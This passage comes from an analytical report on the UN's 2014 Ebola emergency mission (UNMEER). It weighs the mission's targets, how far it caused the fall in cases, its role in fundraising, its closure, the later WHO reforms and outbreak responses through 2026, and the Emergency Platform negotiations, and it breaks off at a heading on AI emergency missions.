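Several of the bodies that later complained about the mission had spent those months waiting. The UN country teams drew up plans, then held back to see what the WHO and the governments would do. UNICEF's evaluators found that the agency had waited too long for the WHO to lead in May and June, and that its Liberian office had asked headquarters for more help and felt ignored. The WHO did not properly seek support from other UN agencies and relief organizations before August, according to a UN summary of the Interim Panel's findings. The panel was also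 surprised to find that many donors, governments and organizations understood either health emergencies or the humanitarian system, but not both, according to another UN summary.

This is a strong defence of taking the lead away from the WHO, but a weaker one of passing over OCHA, because nobody had tried its full system. The clusters were running only in Liberia, and had barely started there when Ban proposed the mission. OCHA is partly to blame for that, because its head chaired the committee that declined to declare a level-three emergency.

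Ban could also have created a small mission with a senior leader, assessed funding and aircraft, and used the clusters for day-to-day coordination, with the WHO in charge of medicine. In September 2014 it was reasonable to worry that the clusters might be too slow at first, but UNMEER was also slow to reach full strength.

In November 2014, the heads of the relief organizations said the mission had "made a real difference" by giving UN agencies a common plan and clear lines of action, but that many NGOs still did not understand how coordination worked in the affected countries. When UNICEF's evaluators later asked the agency's staff about the mission, those at headquarters saw little added value in it, and those in the regional office called it a costly mistake that had come too late.

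## What the mission achieved and how much was its own doing

The mission did fairly well against the targets the UN set for its first 90 days. Responders met most of the 60-day targets, and by February 2015 new cases had fallen sharply in all three countries. It is harder to establish how much of this the mission caused. In Liberia, cases began to fall when the mission had fewer than a hundred international staff in the whole region.

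### The 30-60-90-day plan

The plan's timeline began on 1 October 2014, when the mission started to deploy, although the WHO, David Nabarro, his coalition and the three governments did not adopt it until 10 October. The objectives below come from the United Nations' *Bending the Curve*.

| Deadline | Objectives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Build up treatment units, trained medical staff, supplies and communications | Mission offices open, but many specialists still missing |
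| 60 days, 1 December | Isolate 70 per cent of patients, make 70 per cent of burials safe, cut infections among health workers by 60 per cent | Burial target met in all three countries; isolation target met in Guinea, Liberia and most of Sierra Leone; fewer new infections among health workers in Liberia and Sierra Leone |
| 90 days, 1 January | Isolate all patients, make all burials safe, free the capitals of Ebola, reduce cases overall | Isolation and burials short of 100 per cent; cases in all three capitals; a slight overall fall |

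According to Lupel and Snyder, responders were isolating 28 per cent of patients on 31 October and more than 70 per cent a month later, except in four districts in the west and north of Sierra Leone, including Freetown.

The 60-day results looked doubtful even at the time. Shortly before the deadline, the WHO published figures showing Liberia isolating only 23 per cent of cases and only Guinea on target, according to the South China Morning Post's *Liberia, Sierra Leone fall far short of reaching WHO goals on Ebola*. Common Dreams (2014) put Sierra Leone's rate at about 40 per cent. On 1 December the WHO announced that Liberia was meeting the targets too, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO says Liberia, Guinea meeting Ebola targets* (2014). Liberia can hardly have tripled its isolation rate in a few days, so the two announcements presumably used different data or counted different cases.

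The percentages also covered only the patients and deaths that officials knew about. Anthony Banbury, the head of mission, admitted this on 21 November, when the rates were 55 per cent for isolation and 87 per cent for burials. "[T]hose numbers look better than they are," he told diplomats, according to the UN Security Council's *Peace and security in Africa* (2014).

Burials show how much the UN's figures could leave out. In a United Nations letter of 12 January 2015, Ban estimated that teams were collecting about 95 per cent of reported bodies within 24 hours in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and 88 per cent in Guinea. (Lupel and Snyder date these figures to 1 December, but the figures describe the end of that month.) *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) puts the share much lower when all bodies are counted, with burial teams collecting under half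 in the county around Monrovia and a smaller share elsewhere in Liberia. Many of these deaths had causes other than Ebola, but Ban's figures would not have included an Ebola death that a family hid.

Sebastian Funk, an epidemiologist in London, said in a report carried by infotel.ca that reaching 70 per cent "doesn't really mean a lot", because responders needed to isolate everyone. Meltzer and colleagues had calculated that the epidemic would shrink at about 70 per cent, but their threshold applied to all patients, including those nobody had found.

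A better test of control is whether new patients were already on a list of people known to have been exposed. By 25 January 2015 this was true of all new cases in Liberia, 54 per cent in Guinea and 21 per cent in Sierra Leone, according to the United Nations letter of 10 February. Most new patients in Sierra Leone had therefore caught the virus through contacts that responders had missed. The WHO's *Ebola Response Roadmap Situation Report* (2014) of 24 December states that tracers were following more than 90 per cent of listed contacts but that the lists were short in many districts, which helps to explain why so many were missed.

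### Beds, burial teams and laboratories

Lupel and Snyder write that the build-up produced 37 treatment units. The January United Nations letter they cite gives 265 beds in Guinea, 660 in Liberia and 896 in Sierra Leone, a total of 1,821. Community care centres in Liberia and Sierra Leone had another 394 beds. Lupel and Snyder give the treatment-unit total as 18,211, evidently a misprint with an extra digit.

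The letter also gives 254 burial teams at the end of December, though its country figures add up to 253 and another passage gives 221. Laboratories had increased from 17 to 23, and together they could test 1,700 samples a day.

Other organizations did most of this work. The World Food Programme managed construction of eight treatment units, the Red Cross federation trained hundreds of burial teams, and MSF and African Union doctors helped run the units. The mission contributed transport, information about gaps and pressure to fill them, so its share of the credit depends on how much slower the others would have been without it.

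### The Western Area Surge

The clearest example of the mission filling a gap is the Western Area Surge, an operation in and around Freetown. In the last week of November 2014, Sierra Leone reported 537 confirmed cases, more than four-fifths of the three countries' total, and its western districts were short of treatment beds. Banbury and Nabarro visited President Ernest Bai Koroma to discuss the problem. On 3 December the UN sent a team to help Sierra Leone's National Ebola Response Centre carry out a government plan. The operation began on 17 December.

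Ban's 2016 review dates the surge to November. His January letter is the better source because he wrote it within four weeks of the surge's launch. The letter's dates also fit the review's finding that the mission turned towards coordination in December.

The mission got other organizations to supply beds and convalescent centres, flew blood samples to laboratories and brought in specialists to manage the test data. It also flew in a European Union laboratory from Foya, in a Liberian county that had gone eight weeks without a case. Sierra Leone's bed capacity almost doubled during December, and by the end of the month the Western Area alone had 620 beds.

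Freetown nevertheless reported 149 confirmed cases in the last week of December, its highest weekly total until then. Ban had expected the count to rise at first, because more people were looking for patients. Across Sierra Leone, weekly cases fell to 337 at the end of December, 117 in mid-January and 65 a week later.

The surge can hardly explain the first part of that decline, because symptoms can take up to three weeks to appear and the surge was only two weeks old when the national figure reached 337. It could well have contributed to the steeper fall in January, but even then the mission was supporting a government plan that depended on other organizations' beds and staff.

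### The office in Mali

Mali's first patient, reported on 23 October, infected nobody else there. A second case, reported in Bamako on 11 November, led to six more. Six of the eight patients died, including two health workers.

On 21 November, Banbury told the UN Security Council that Ban had that day ordered the mission to set up in Mali immediately, so that the UN would act earlier than it had in neighbouring countries. The Bamako office was working five days later. OCHA sent a disaster assessment team, and the UN peacekeeping mission in Mali lent people and equipment.

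Five days was fast, but the virus may have stopped spreading before the office opened. Health workers monitor contacts for 21 days after their last exposure, and Mali's last contacts completed that period on 15 December. The last known exposure must therefore have been around 24 November, two days before the office became operational. Mission staff could still help monitor contacts and prepare for another case. But the Malian government had been preparing since May and had set up an emergency operations centre and appointed a coordinator who reported directly to the president.

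### When cases fell

The mission reached full capacity between 31 October and 14 November at the earliest. People already infected could take up to three weeks to fall ill, so most of the mission's effect on case numbers should have appeared from late November onwards. The figures below come from the UN's letters of January and February 2015.

| Country | Highest weekly count in the letters | Week to 31 December | Week to 1 February |
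|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | More than 450, mid-September | 31 | 5 |
| Sierra Leone | 537, late November | 337 | 80 |
| Guinea | 156, week to 24 December | 144 | 39 |

Liberia's September figure is less certain than the others. It may include suspected cases, and the February letter gives a lower figure of "more than 350". The timing of the decline is much clearer, because independent records from the county around Monrovia, which had about half of Liberia's cases, show the same pattern.

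*Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) compares treatment unit admissions, laboratory tests and body collections. Weekly admissions peaked at 255 in the week of 22 September and fell to about 70 by late October. Burial teams and one treatment unit's crematorium collected 380 bodies in the week of 15 September and 160 in the week of 20 October. Positive tests fell by more than half.

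The county had spare beds by October, which suggests that admissions were not falling merely for lack of beds. A survey that month found no sign that families were secretly burying more of their dead to avoid compulsory cremation.

The treatment units that handled Monrovia's peak also opened before the mission deployed, two on 17 August and another on 20 September, the day after the General Assembly endorsed the mission. The later study by Nyenswah and colleagues puts Liberia's national peak in early October, before the mission reached full capacity. In Lofa County, where Liberia's epidemic began, transmission was falling from early August, according to the modelling study *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*. The mission may have helped keep Liberia's cases falling, but it cannot have started the decline.

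The mission may have helped reduce cases in Sierra Leone, which peaked at about the right time. But the timing fits equally well with the work of the National Ebola Response Centre, which the government had set up in October with British military help.

The mission should have made the most difference in Guinea, because no foreign government gave it as much help as Liberia or Sierra Leone received. Yet Guinea's weekly cases fluctuated around an average of 106 from September and fell clearly only in January. Guinea was also the hardest place to work. The number of prefectures where communities resisted responders, sometimes violently, rose from 16 in October to 22 in December. The late decline in cases is hard to reconcile with a large and rapid effect from the mission, though it does not prove that the mission failed there.

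### Who else could have brought cases down

An epidemic shrinks when its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, falls below one. If that number starts at R, responders and communities together must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmission. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* cites estimates for West Africa of between 1.2 and 2.2, which would require a reduction of between 17 and 55 per cent. At the lower end, a fairly small change in behaviour or treatment could have turned growth into decline. If several such changes happened together, the case curve alone could not show which was responsible.

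**Changed behaviour** is a strong candidate. The same study cites a survey of people infected after exposure at funerals, in which 65 per cent of those who answered had touched the corpse. This share fell significantly after October 2014. Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, simulated the county's epidemic with and without changes in behaviour, given the treatment beds available. Only the version with changed behaviour fitted the recorded cases well.

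Beds mattered too, because people who seek treatment need somewhere to go. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* estimates that the share of Lofa's patients seeking care roughly doubled during the outbreak, and that isolating these patients cut the number of people they infected by 62 per cent. WHO assistant director-general Bruce Aylward said safe burials alone "are not enough to slow the epidemic", according to the United Nations. He said responders had caught up with the virus only where they had both burial teams and isolation beds.

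Banbury told the Security Council that the UN took "absolutely no credit" for the communities' achievement, though he credited the wider response, including the UN system, with part of the progress. He had good reason to promote the mission, so his caution deserves some weight.

National governments had also acted before the mission arrived. In late July, Liberia's health ministry put a single manager in charge of the response, with authority over working groups that included foreign partners. In a 2016 study, Nyenswah and colleagues, including Peter Graaff, who had headed the mission in Liberia, conclude that no single factor explains how the country controlled Ebola. They list government leadership, international help, sound technical work, flexibility, openness and community efforts.

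*Incident Management Systems Are Essential for Effective Coordination of Large Disease Outbreaks* (Olu, Lamunu and colleagues, 2016) credits Sierra Leone's National Ebola Response Centre and calls the mission's impact there "limited". According to the paper, the mission lacked expertise in Ebola and duplicated the work of the national and district centres. Some districts had at least three people who considered themselves in charge of coordination. Most of the paper's authors worked for the WHO, which had lost its leading role to the mission, so they were not neutral. But Ban's reviewers, who were much friendlier to the mission, also found its district coordination weak.

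MSF had the longest record of treating patients. It opened a 120-bed unit in Monrovia in mid-August, when hospitals were turning people away. By the end of January 2015 it had treated more than 4,800 confirmed patients across the region, equal to about a fifth of all cases reported by then.

Foreign governments supplied what the mission could not. The US military helped set up a laboratory network in Liberia, and Cuba and other countries sent medical staff. The African Union had deployed more than 800 health workers by early February. In Sierra Leone, British forces built a treatment unit for infected responders and guaranteed evacuation to Britain for those who were foreign.

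For *The political economy of expedience* (2023), Boland, Balabanova and Mayhew interviewed 110 people who had worked on Sierra Leone's response. Few patients used the British medical services, but several officials and aid workers said that guaranteed access to them had persuaded charities to send staff. Most interviewees considered the British and Sierra Leonean militaries' help valuable. These are opinions, however, and the interviews covered districts that Ebola reached relatively late, when more help was available.

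Treatment units probably explain only part of Liberia's decline. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) compares an earlier projection of about 23,000 Liberian cases by 31 October with the 6,525 that Liberia reported. It estimates that admitting patients to treatment units had prevented 2,244 cases since 23 September. That is about a seventh of the difference, although the projection itself may have been too high. Many later units were of little use. Liberia built 25 of a planned 27, but three never opened and many others stayed largely empty.

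The mission more plausibly helped with the small rural outbreaks that followed. From late 2014, Liberian health officials sent teams quickly to remote villages to isolate patients and trace contacts, and the mission and its partners provided air transport. In the outbreaks that researchers analysed, the average number of people each patient infected fell by 94 per cent after this rapid response began. There was no control group, and people were already more careful by then. The fall is still some evidence that getting responders to villages sooner could reduce transmission, and the mission was best at transport.

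### Why the 90-day clock flatters the mission

Lupel and Snyder report that some responders resented a measure of success that began with the mission's arrival, because they had already been fighting the epidemic for months. Lupel and Snyder still consider the plan a useful benchmark for whether the mission met its own goals, but it is a poor measure of what the mission caused.

The starting date leaves out the months the UN had already lost. It also falls close to the peak of Liberia's epidemic and just after the United States, Britain and France had announced large deployments. Other people's work would therefore have produced some progress over the next 90 days even if the mission had done nothing.

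Some of the measures improve automatically as an epidemic shrinks. During January 2015, Liberia cut its treatment beds from 546 to 470, yet the number of beds per reported case rose from 15.1 to 36.6 because there were so few new patients. A country can likewise reach a target for the share of patients in isolation without adding beds.

On 1 December, Banbury made an even more favourable comparison, saying that planners had prepared for up to 10,000 new cases a week and that the actual number was less than a tenth of that (United Nations, 2014). The worst case had not happened, but the comparison does not establish why.

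### Did the mission bring in the money?

Lupel and Snyder count the surge of political and financial support among the mission's most important effects. They compare the $155 million that donors had delivered by September 2014 with the $5.1 billion that the response had received by January 2015. But only 49 per cent of the later sum, about $2.5 billion, had been disbursed. If the later figure includes only disbursed money, funding grew 16-fold in four months instead of 33-fold, which is still a very large increase.

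Other events in those months could have prompted donors to help. The CDC published its projection, and patients in the United States and Spain infected other people there. Some large donors had announced their help before the mission existed.

The UN's own appeals also raised money more slowly than the total suggests. At the end of December its trust fund had $141 million in pledges and deposits, less than 3 per cent of the $5.1 billion. Donors had given or promised $1.16 billion towards the $1.5 billion the UN wanted for its wider Ebola plan. AFP's *Targets being met against 'stupid' Ebola, claims WHO* (2014) reports that earlier that month Aylward complained that responders were doing many things "on the cheap" because donors had delivered only about $920 million of the $1.55 billion pledged.

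The best evidence for the mission's influence is that UN bodies told Ban's reviewers it had helped them raise money. Many of them disliked how the mission worked, so they had little reason to exaggerate its help. The mission probably led donors to give sooner and encouraged some who would otherwise have held back. There is much weaker evidence for the claim that it brought in most of the $5.1 billion.

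### What would separate cause from coincidence

Researchers could test the claim about money by examining the pledges of individual governments that had announced nothing substantial by 17 September and had no Ebola patients of their own. They would check whether these governments gave more after the mission's creation than after the WHO's appeals in August. Interviews and internal papers could show whether officials had the mission in mind.

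By the end of December 2014, the mission's field crisis managers covered 11 of the 18 affected prefectures in Guinea. Researchers could test the mission's effect on cases by comparing the change in transmission after the managers arrived with the change over the same weeks in the other seven prefectures. This would help to rule out causes that affected the whole country, such as radio campaigns.

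The managers probably went first to the places with the most patients, where case counts could also fall the most. A fair comparison would have to match prefectures by their earlier case counts and account for when beds, burial teams and other organizations arrived. No published study appears to have done this. Data from remote areas were poor and some communities hid cases, so a good comparison might no longer be possible.

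### What the targets left out

The response concentrated on Ebola at the expense of other needs. Liberia's health ministry estimated that fewer than 45 per cent of the country's public health facilities were working at the end of 2014. Across the region, patients with malaria, pneumonia, tuberculosis and typhoid often went untreated. According to Lupel and Snyder, some of these diseases caused more illness and death than Ebola did. Vaccination programmes had been in disarray since May, and about 10,000 schools were closed.

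Women faced particular risks because they cared for sick relatives and made up most of the front-line health workers, as Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, told the Security Council in November. The UN Population Fund expected about 100,000 births with life-threatening complications in the affected countries in 2015. Yet Lupel and Snyder found the response "largely gender-blind", with little separate data on women and few measures designed for them. MSF did not open a treatment unit for pregnant women with Ebola in Sierra Leone until early 2015.

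Community engagement was one of the four lines of action, but the headline targets covered patients and burials, not public trust in the responders. Boston Consulting Group, which had advised the WHO on the 30-60-90-day plan, later concluded that the response had been too "virus centric". *Examining the militarised hierarchy of Sierra Leone's Ebola response* (Boland, Balabanova and Mayhew, 2023) found that the country's new response centres usually excluded local groups that had been fighting the outbreak in their own communities. Soldiers often guarded the gates, and meetings took place behind locked doors.

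Lupel and Snyder defend the mission's narrow focus as reasonable in September 2014, when cases were multiplying and its job was to stop them. Clinics could not reopen safely while any patient might have Ebola, so stopping the virus also helped people with other illnesses. This defence is less convincing by December, especially in Liberia, where patients filled only 12 per cent of Ebola treatment beds. Liberia eventually converted one planned Ebola unit to treat people with other severe infections.

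## Closure of the mission and what the UN built instead of repeating it

Ban's staff began planning the mission's closure in February 2015, when new cases had fallen sharply. The mission closed on 31 July, while a few people a week were still falling ill in Guinea and Sierra Leone. The UN does not appear to have created another such mission since, even for COVID-19 or for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026. Instead, it rebuilt the emergency side of the WHO and changed the rules of the relief system. António Guterres, who succeeded Ban as Secretary-General in 2017, also asked member states to agree in advance on a procedure for any global crisis, with little success.

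### Closing before the last case

Ban had originally promised to disband the mission once Ebola was no longer a grave threat, so he could close it before the last patient recovered. At a retreat in Accra in February 2015, his chief of staff led the work on a timetable and benchmarks for the exit. Ban told the General Assembly that month that the mission would gradually hand over its work and equipment to the UN teams in each country, at a pace that depended on the local epidemic and on what those teams could take on.

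People working in the affected countries resisted the plan because they feared that a withdrawal would falsely signal the end of the outbreak and make it harder to raise money. Nabarro's office prepared messages for different audiences to counter that impression, but the worry persisted. The United Nations lessons-learned report concluded that planning an exit so early does not come naturally to the UN system, and some interviewees thought that more frequent communication would have helped.

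The mission closed its office in Mali on 31 March, the one in Liberia on 31 May, and those in Guinea and Sierra Leone on 31 July. The objectors' case gained some support when new cases of Ebola appeared in Liberia at the end of June, a month after the office there had closed. The WHO had declared the country free of the disease on 9 May.

On 1 August the WHO took over the UN's Ebola response through the Inter-agency Collaboration on Ebola, under the direct authority of the WHO Director-General. The Ebola Crisis Managers stayed on in Guinea and Sierra Leone, and Nabarro remained Special Envoy. By March 2016 the WHO had declared the original transmission over in all three countries. Small flare-ups followed because the virus persisted in some survivors, but responders contained them quickly.

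The early closure therefore seems to have done little harm. But this is better evidence about changing management than about withdrawing, since many of the same people kept working under the WHO. The handover also depended on having organizations to take over the work. By mid-2015 the agencies wanted it back, and the WHO was good at the remaining tasks of tracing contacts and investigating single cases.

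### Rebuilding the WHO

Ban had created the mission largely because the WHO could not run a large operation, so the obvious way to avoid needing another was to give the WHO that ability. In *WHO steps up its role in health emergencies*, Nabarro described a plan by a group advising Margaret Chan on reform. The group proposed a single emergency programme across the whole organization, answering only to the Director-General. This would bypass the regional offices, whose autonomy had left staff unsure who was in charge in early 2014. The programme would have its own procedures for sending people, supplies and money. The WHO, which had typically given advice, would also have to take responsibility for making sure that a response happened.

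The World Health Assembly approved the WHO Health Emergencies Programme in May 2016. *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), a UN policy brief by Guterres, traces the programme directly to the West African outbreak.

Member states also gave the WHO a contingency fund, with a target of $100 million, so that it could start work before donors answered an appeal. A fund of that size would have covered the $71 million that the WHO thought it needed in early August 2014, but only a sixth of the $600 million it needed a month later. It could pay for the fast start the WHO had lacked, but not for a long campaign. The fund relies on voluntary contributions, whereas the mission's initial funding came from assessed contributions.

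Nabarro told the interviewer at the time that money tends to arrive during a crisis, but that the WHO has to build its capacity between crises.

### New rules for the Secretariat and the relief agencies

UNMEER had to request special measures during the epidemic. A panel on peace operations recommended that the UN have such measures ready in advance, and in March 2016 Ban reported that he was introducing them. These "standing administrative measures" would take effect once the UN certified a crisis or the start-up of a new operation.

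Ban's reviewers warned that the measures were "not a panacea" because they would be limited in scope and managers would still need a staffing plan and agreements with governments and specialized agencies. UNMEER had trouble finding epidemiologists despite its special measures, which supports the warning.

In 2016 the relief agencies' Inter-Agency Standing Committee also adopted a separate procedure for infectious diseases, which brings the WHO's Director-General into the decision to mobilize the whole relief system. This made it harder for the heads of the agencies to treat an epidemic as purely a matter for the WHO, as they had in August 2014. The committee later replaced the term "level three" for such a mobilization with "system-wide scale-up".

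### Ebola in the DRC, 2018 to 2020

The first hard test of the reforms was an outbreak in the eastern DRC that began in August 2018, lasted almost two years and killed 2,287 people. Responders now had an effective vaccine, but they were working in a war zone, where armed groups and angry residents attacked them.

Congo's government and the WHO led the response alone for most of the first year. On 23 May 2019, after more than 1,200 people had died, the UN appointed David Gressly as Emergency Ebola Response Coordinator. In The EastAfrican's *UN Ebola chief to tackle security, political issues in Congo* (2019), the UN and the WHO describe his job as coordinating international support and ensuring the political and security conditions the response needed. A few days after his appointment, the relief chiefs activated their new scale-up procedure.

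Gressly had been deputy head of the UN peacekeeping mission in the DRC since 2015, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints David Gressly of United States*, so Guterres was giving a new task to an official who already had access to peacekeepers, aircraft and political contacts. For the WHO, Ibrahima Socé Fall, who had run UNMEER's office in Mali, directed work in the field.

This was much lighter than UNMEER and avoided several of its faults, including a headquarters outside the affected area, but it was not faster. The WHO's advisers recommended three times against declaring an international emergency before the Director-General did so in July 2019. The new programme had given the WHO more ability to act, but the organization was still reluctant to declare an emergency formally.

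### COVID-19

COVID-19 was a far larger emergency, and the UN again did not create a special mission. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and soon led a crisis management team for the whole UN system. In April the heads of the relief organizations activated the scale-up procedure worldwide.

In his 2023 brief, Guterres wrote that the world's response to COVID-19 was "insufficiently coordinated" and that governments and international bodies had been ill-equipped for an emergency of that size. New schemes for sharing vaccines, such as COVAX, started quickly, but politics distorted the distribution. Poorer countries also struggled to finance their economic recovery.

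A mission like UNMEER would probably not have solved these problems. UNMEER helped move aircraft, vehicles and specialists into three small countries from places that had no epidemic. In 2020 every potential donor had its own outbreak, and governments were competing for the same masks and vaccines. The great powers also no longer agreed. The Security Council had agreed on Ebola within days in 2014, but it took until July 2020 to adopt a resolution on the pandemic, after a long dispute between the United States and China over whether to mention the WHO.

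### The outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Ebola outbreaks in Uganda and the DRC each ended within about three months with fewer than 70 cases, so neither raised the question of a mission.

The outbreak that the DRC declared on 15 May 2026 is a much closer parallel to 2014. It began in Ituri province, in the north-east, and the cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the one that struck West Africa. There were 5,515 cases in the first 100 days, compared with 635 confirmed in the same period in West Africa, according to the United Nations' *Response must outpace spread of Ebola*. Responders in 2014 missed many early cases, so these figures overstate the difference, but the 2026 outbreak was still much larger at that stage. By mid-November, after six months, there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces (WHO, 2026), almost half as many deaths as in the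 entire West African epidemic.

The UN took its formal steps much sooner this time. Days in this table run from the date the first affected country declared the outbreak.

| Step | West Africa, 2014 | DRC, 2018–2020 | DRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an international emergency | 139 days | 350 days | 2 days |
| UN names a coordinator | 143 days (Nabarro) | 295 days (Gressly) | 34 days (Harneis) |
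| UN creates a separate mission | 181 days | Never | None reported |

The WHO announced its decision in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). It delivered 11.5 tonnes of supplies within 72 hours of the DRC's declaration, partly from emergency depots in Dakar and Nairobi (WHO). In June it published a joint plan with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, to raise $518 million over six months (WHO, 2026).

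On 18 June the UN announced that Julien Harneis, who had led its relief work in Yemen, would be Senior Ebola Coordinator, based in Bunia, the capital of Ituri. Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, chose him after consulting the WHO's Director-General, according to the news summary *UN appoints Julien Harneis as Senior Ebola Coordinator for DRC response* (Feedbagel, 2026). The post closely follows the advice of Ban's reviewers. It is senior, near the epicentre and part of the existing relief system, and it came with no new regional headquarters.

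In allAfrica's *DR Congo Ebola Response Making Progress, but More Support Urgently Needed* (2026), Harneis praised the arrangement, crediting close work between the government, UN agencies and charities with adding 440 treatment beds to about 900 in a month. Coordination is his job, so he has an interest in saying it works. But the obstacles he listed were mostly unrelated to coordination: attacks on health workers, roads where trucks get stuck, too few specialized medical teams, and a shortage of money.

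Funding has been the clearest weakness. On 27 August Guterres said that the humanitarian response had only 48 per cent of the funding it needed and that current resources would last only weeks. He asked for another $1.1 billion and spoke of a "virus of indifference", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Condemns 'Indifference' As Ebola Cases Mount in DR Congo* (2026). By early September Fletcher had released more than $57 million from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, which donors pay into in advance. That is more than the $49.9 million the Assembly first authorized for UNMEER, before adjusting for inflation. The UN can therefore start a response quickly without a mission, but it still has to appeal for the money to continue.

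The size of the epidemic does not show whether the lighter arrangement failed, because responders had no proven vaccine against the Bundibugyo virus and the outbreak spread through a region with a million displaced people in Ituri alone. Neighbouring Uganda, also supported by the WHO, had 20 confirmed cases and ended its outbreak in August. In *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), the columnist Mukesh Kapila, a former UN official, looked for data to separate the effects of conflict, weak clinics and international mistakes, and found that nobody could do so systematically. He still thinks war and aid cuts cannot explain everything. Four health workers died in four days in a mining town in April, a classic sign of a virus like Ebola, but an alert that reached the WHO in Geneva on 5 May caused little alarm.

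### Why there was no second mission

No UN document seems to give a formal reason for not repeating the mission, so the reason has to be inferred from the circumstances. The WHO now has an emergency programme and a duty to run responses, which removes Ban's main argument for the mission in 2014. The DRC also had a peacekeeping mission and a large relief operation in place during both of its big outbreaks. In 2014 only Liberia had anything comparable.

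Whether a UN-led mission is suitable also depends on the affected governments. In August 2014, three presidents asked the UN to take charge of coordination. The DRC has had 17 Ebola outbreaks and has its own experts. The *Joint statement by the Government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, issued with WHO, describes the government as "firmly leading" the response, with WHO and the rest of the UN in support, and a mission under a UN chief would fit badly with that arrangement.

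The 2026 response was short of money and attention above all. A new mission might have supplied some of both, as UNMEER's creation had helped UN bodies to raise money. But it would have taken weeks to staff and drawn on the same few specialists, and the response's own coordinator did not name poor coordination among its problems. A special pledging conference, or a vote to give existing bodies more assessed contributions, would address the shortage more directly.

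### The Emergency Platform

Guterres concluded from COVID-19 that the UN needed a procedure for crises that cut across many fields. He proposed an "Emergency Platform" in 2021 and set out the details in his March 2023 brief. It would be a set of agreed protocols, not a standing body. The protocols would apply in a "complex global shock", an event that severely disrupts life for much of the world's population and spreads across several sectors. Guterres would then bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and charities and get them to commit to specific actions. His examples included pandemics, destructive activity in cyberspace and a major accident in outer space.

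Guterres asked the Assembly for standing authority to convene a platform "automatically". In practice, he would decide after consulting the Assembly's president, the affected governments and the relevant agencies. He would also consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether an existing body could handle it. Each platform would last for a fixed period, which he could extend.

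Parts of the design address problems that UNMEER faced. The UN would prepare a roster of specialists in advance, with signed agreements for lending them, so that officials would not have to negotiate these terms during an emergency. Specialized agencies would "cooperate with and report to" the Secretary-General while remaining accountable to their own governing bodies.

In other ways the platform would have been much weaker than the mission. It would have relied on existing resources and borrowed staff, with no aircraft, field offices or assessed budget. It might not have applied to West Africa in 2014, because the brief excludes regional crises without global consequences.

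Guterres had already set up a similar arrangement without first asking the General Assembly. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he created the Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance. The Assembly welcomed his initiative a month later, much as it had welcomed Ban's intention to create UNMEER. This precedent made it easier to argue that Guterres did not need new authority.

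### From standing authority to "consider approaches"

*Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024), a policy brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports that member states mostly liked the idea of better coordination. But some governments in the global South feared that a platform would infringe on their sovereignty. Other critics said that the Secretary-General could already do what a platform would do, and that a formal procedure would only slow him down. Some wanted fixed numerical triggers, which Guterres had deliberately avoided, to keep politics out of the decision to convene a platform.

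The proposal also caused trouble over money and fairness. It offered no new funds. Hoffman expected developing countries to argue that a crisis would count as "global" only once it hurt rich states, and that a debt crisis confined to poor states might never qualify. Some also wanted those who caused a shock to pay more towards the response.

Diplomats negotiated the text during 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on UN reform. Each draft would have committed member states to less than Guterres had proposed.

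| Text | What the Secretary-General would do |
|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Use standing authority to convene a platform in a global shock |
| First draft, January 2024 | Develop protocols and convene a platform when a shock occurs |
| Second draft, May | Convene "emergency platforms", and consult states on the protocols |
| Third draft, July | Develop protocols with states, including criteria for starting and ending a platform |
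| Fourth draft, August | Present protocols for states to consider |
| Action 54, September | Consider approaches, within existing authorities and in consultation with states |

Just before the summit, Hoffman predicted that states would agree on some kind of coordination mechanism, but they did not. In the final wording, quoted in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, they asked the Secretary-General to consider how to strengthen the UN's response without duplicating the work of existing bodies. The wording includes no mention of a platform, protocols or a trigger.

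Guterres's office has followed this up slowly. By mid-2025 it had set up an internal task team and written a short paper listing existing mechanisms and proposing definitions, and it planned to consult member states in the last quarter. The UN does not appear to have published any result. Diplomats discussed the Pact as a whole in February 2026, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), and again in April, when they tried to connect it with a wider drive to streamline the UN. They will review the Pact in 2028.

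### Did the UN reject the model?

The record partly supports that reading. The UN apparently did not repeat UNMEER in any of the three large epidemics that followed. Member states had complained about the mission's top-heavy structure, and a decade later they declined to endorse even a temporary forum with no budget of its own.

Ban's reviewers had favoured a lighter model over simply repeating the mission. By 2026 the UN had most of that model in place for an epidemic: a senior coordinator at the epicentre, supply depots within reach, and two funds that could pay for the first weeks. For health emergencies, the UN arguably kept the useful parts of the mission without keeping a separate body.

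UNMEER's assessed funding was among its most valuable features, but the later arrangements rely on voluntary money. UNMEER's head reported directly to the Secretary-General, while the relief chief appointed Harneis. It is unclear whether this has reduced his influence with governments, but Ban's reviewers thought the Secretary-General's personal backing had mattered a great deal.

Outside health and disaster relief, there was no equivalent of the WHO's programme to preserve the mission's useful parts. The Emergency Platform was the attempt to create one, and Action 54 put nothing in its place. But the phrase "within existing authorities" also leaves those authorities intact, so in a new kind of crisis a Secretary-General could still announce a mission as Ban did, and would have to ask the Assembly to pay for it.

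## Whether the UN could authorize an AI emergency mission in the same way

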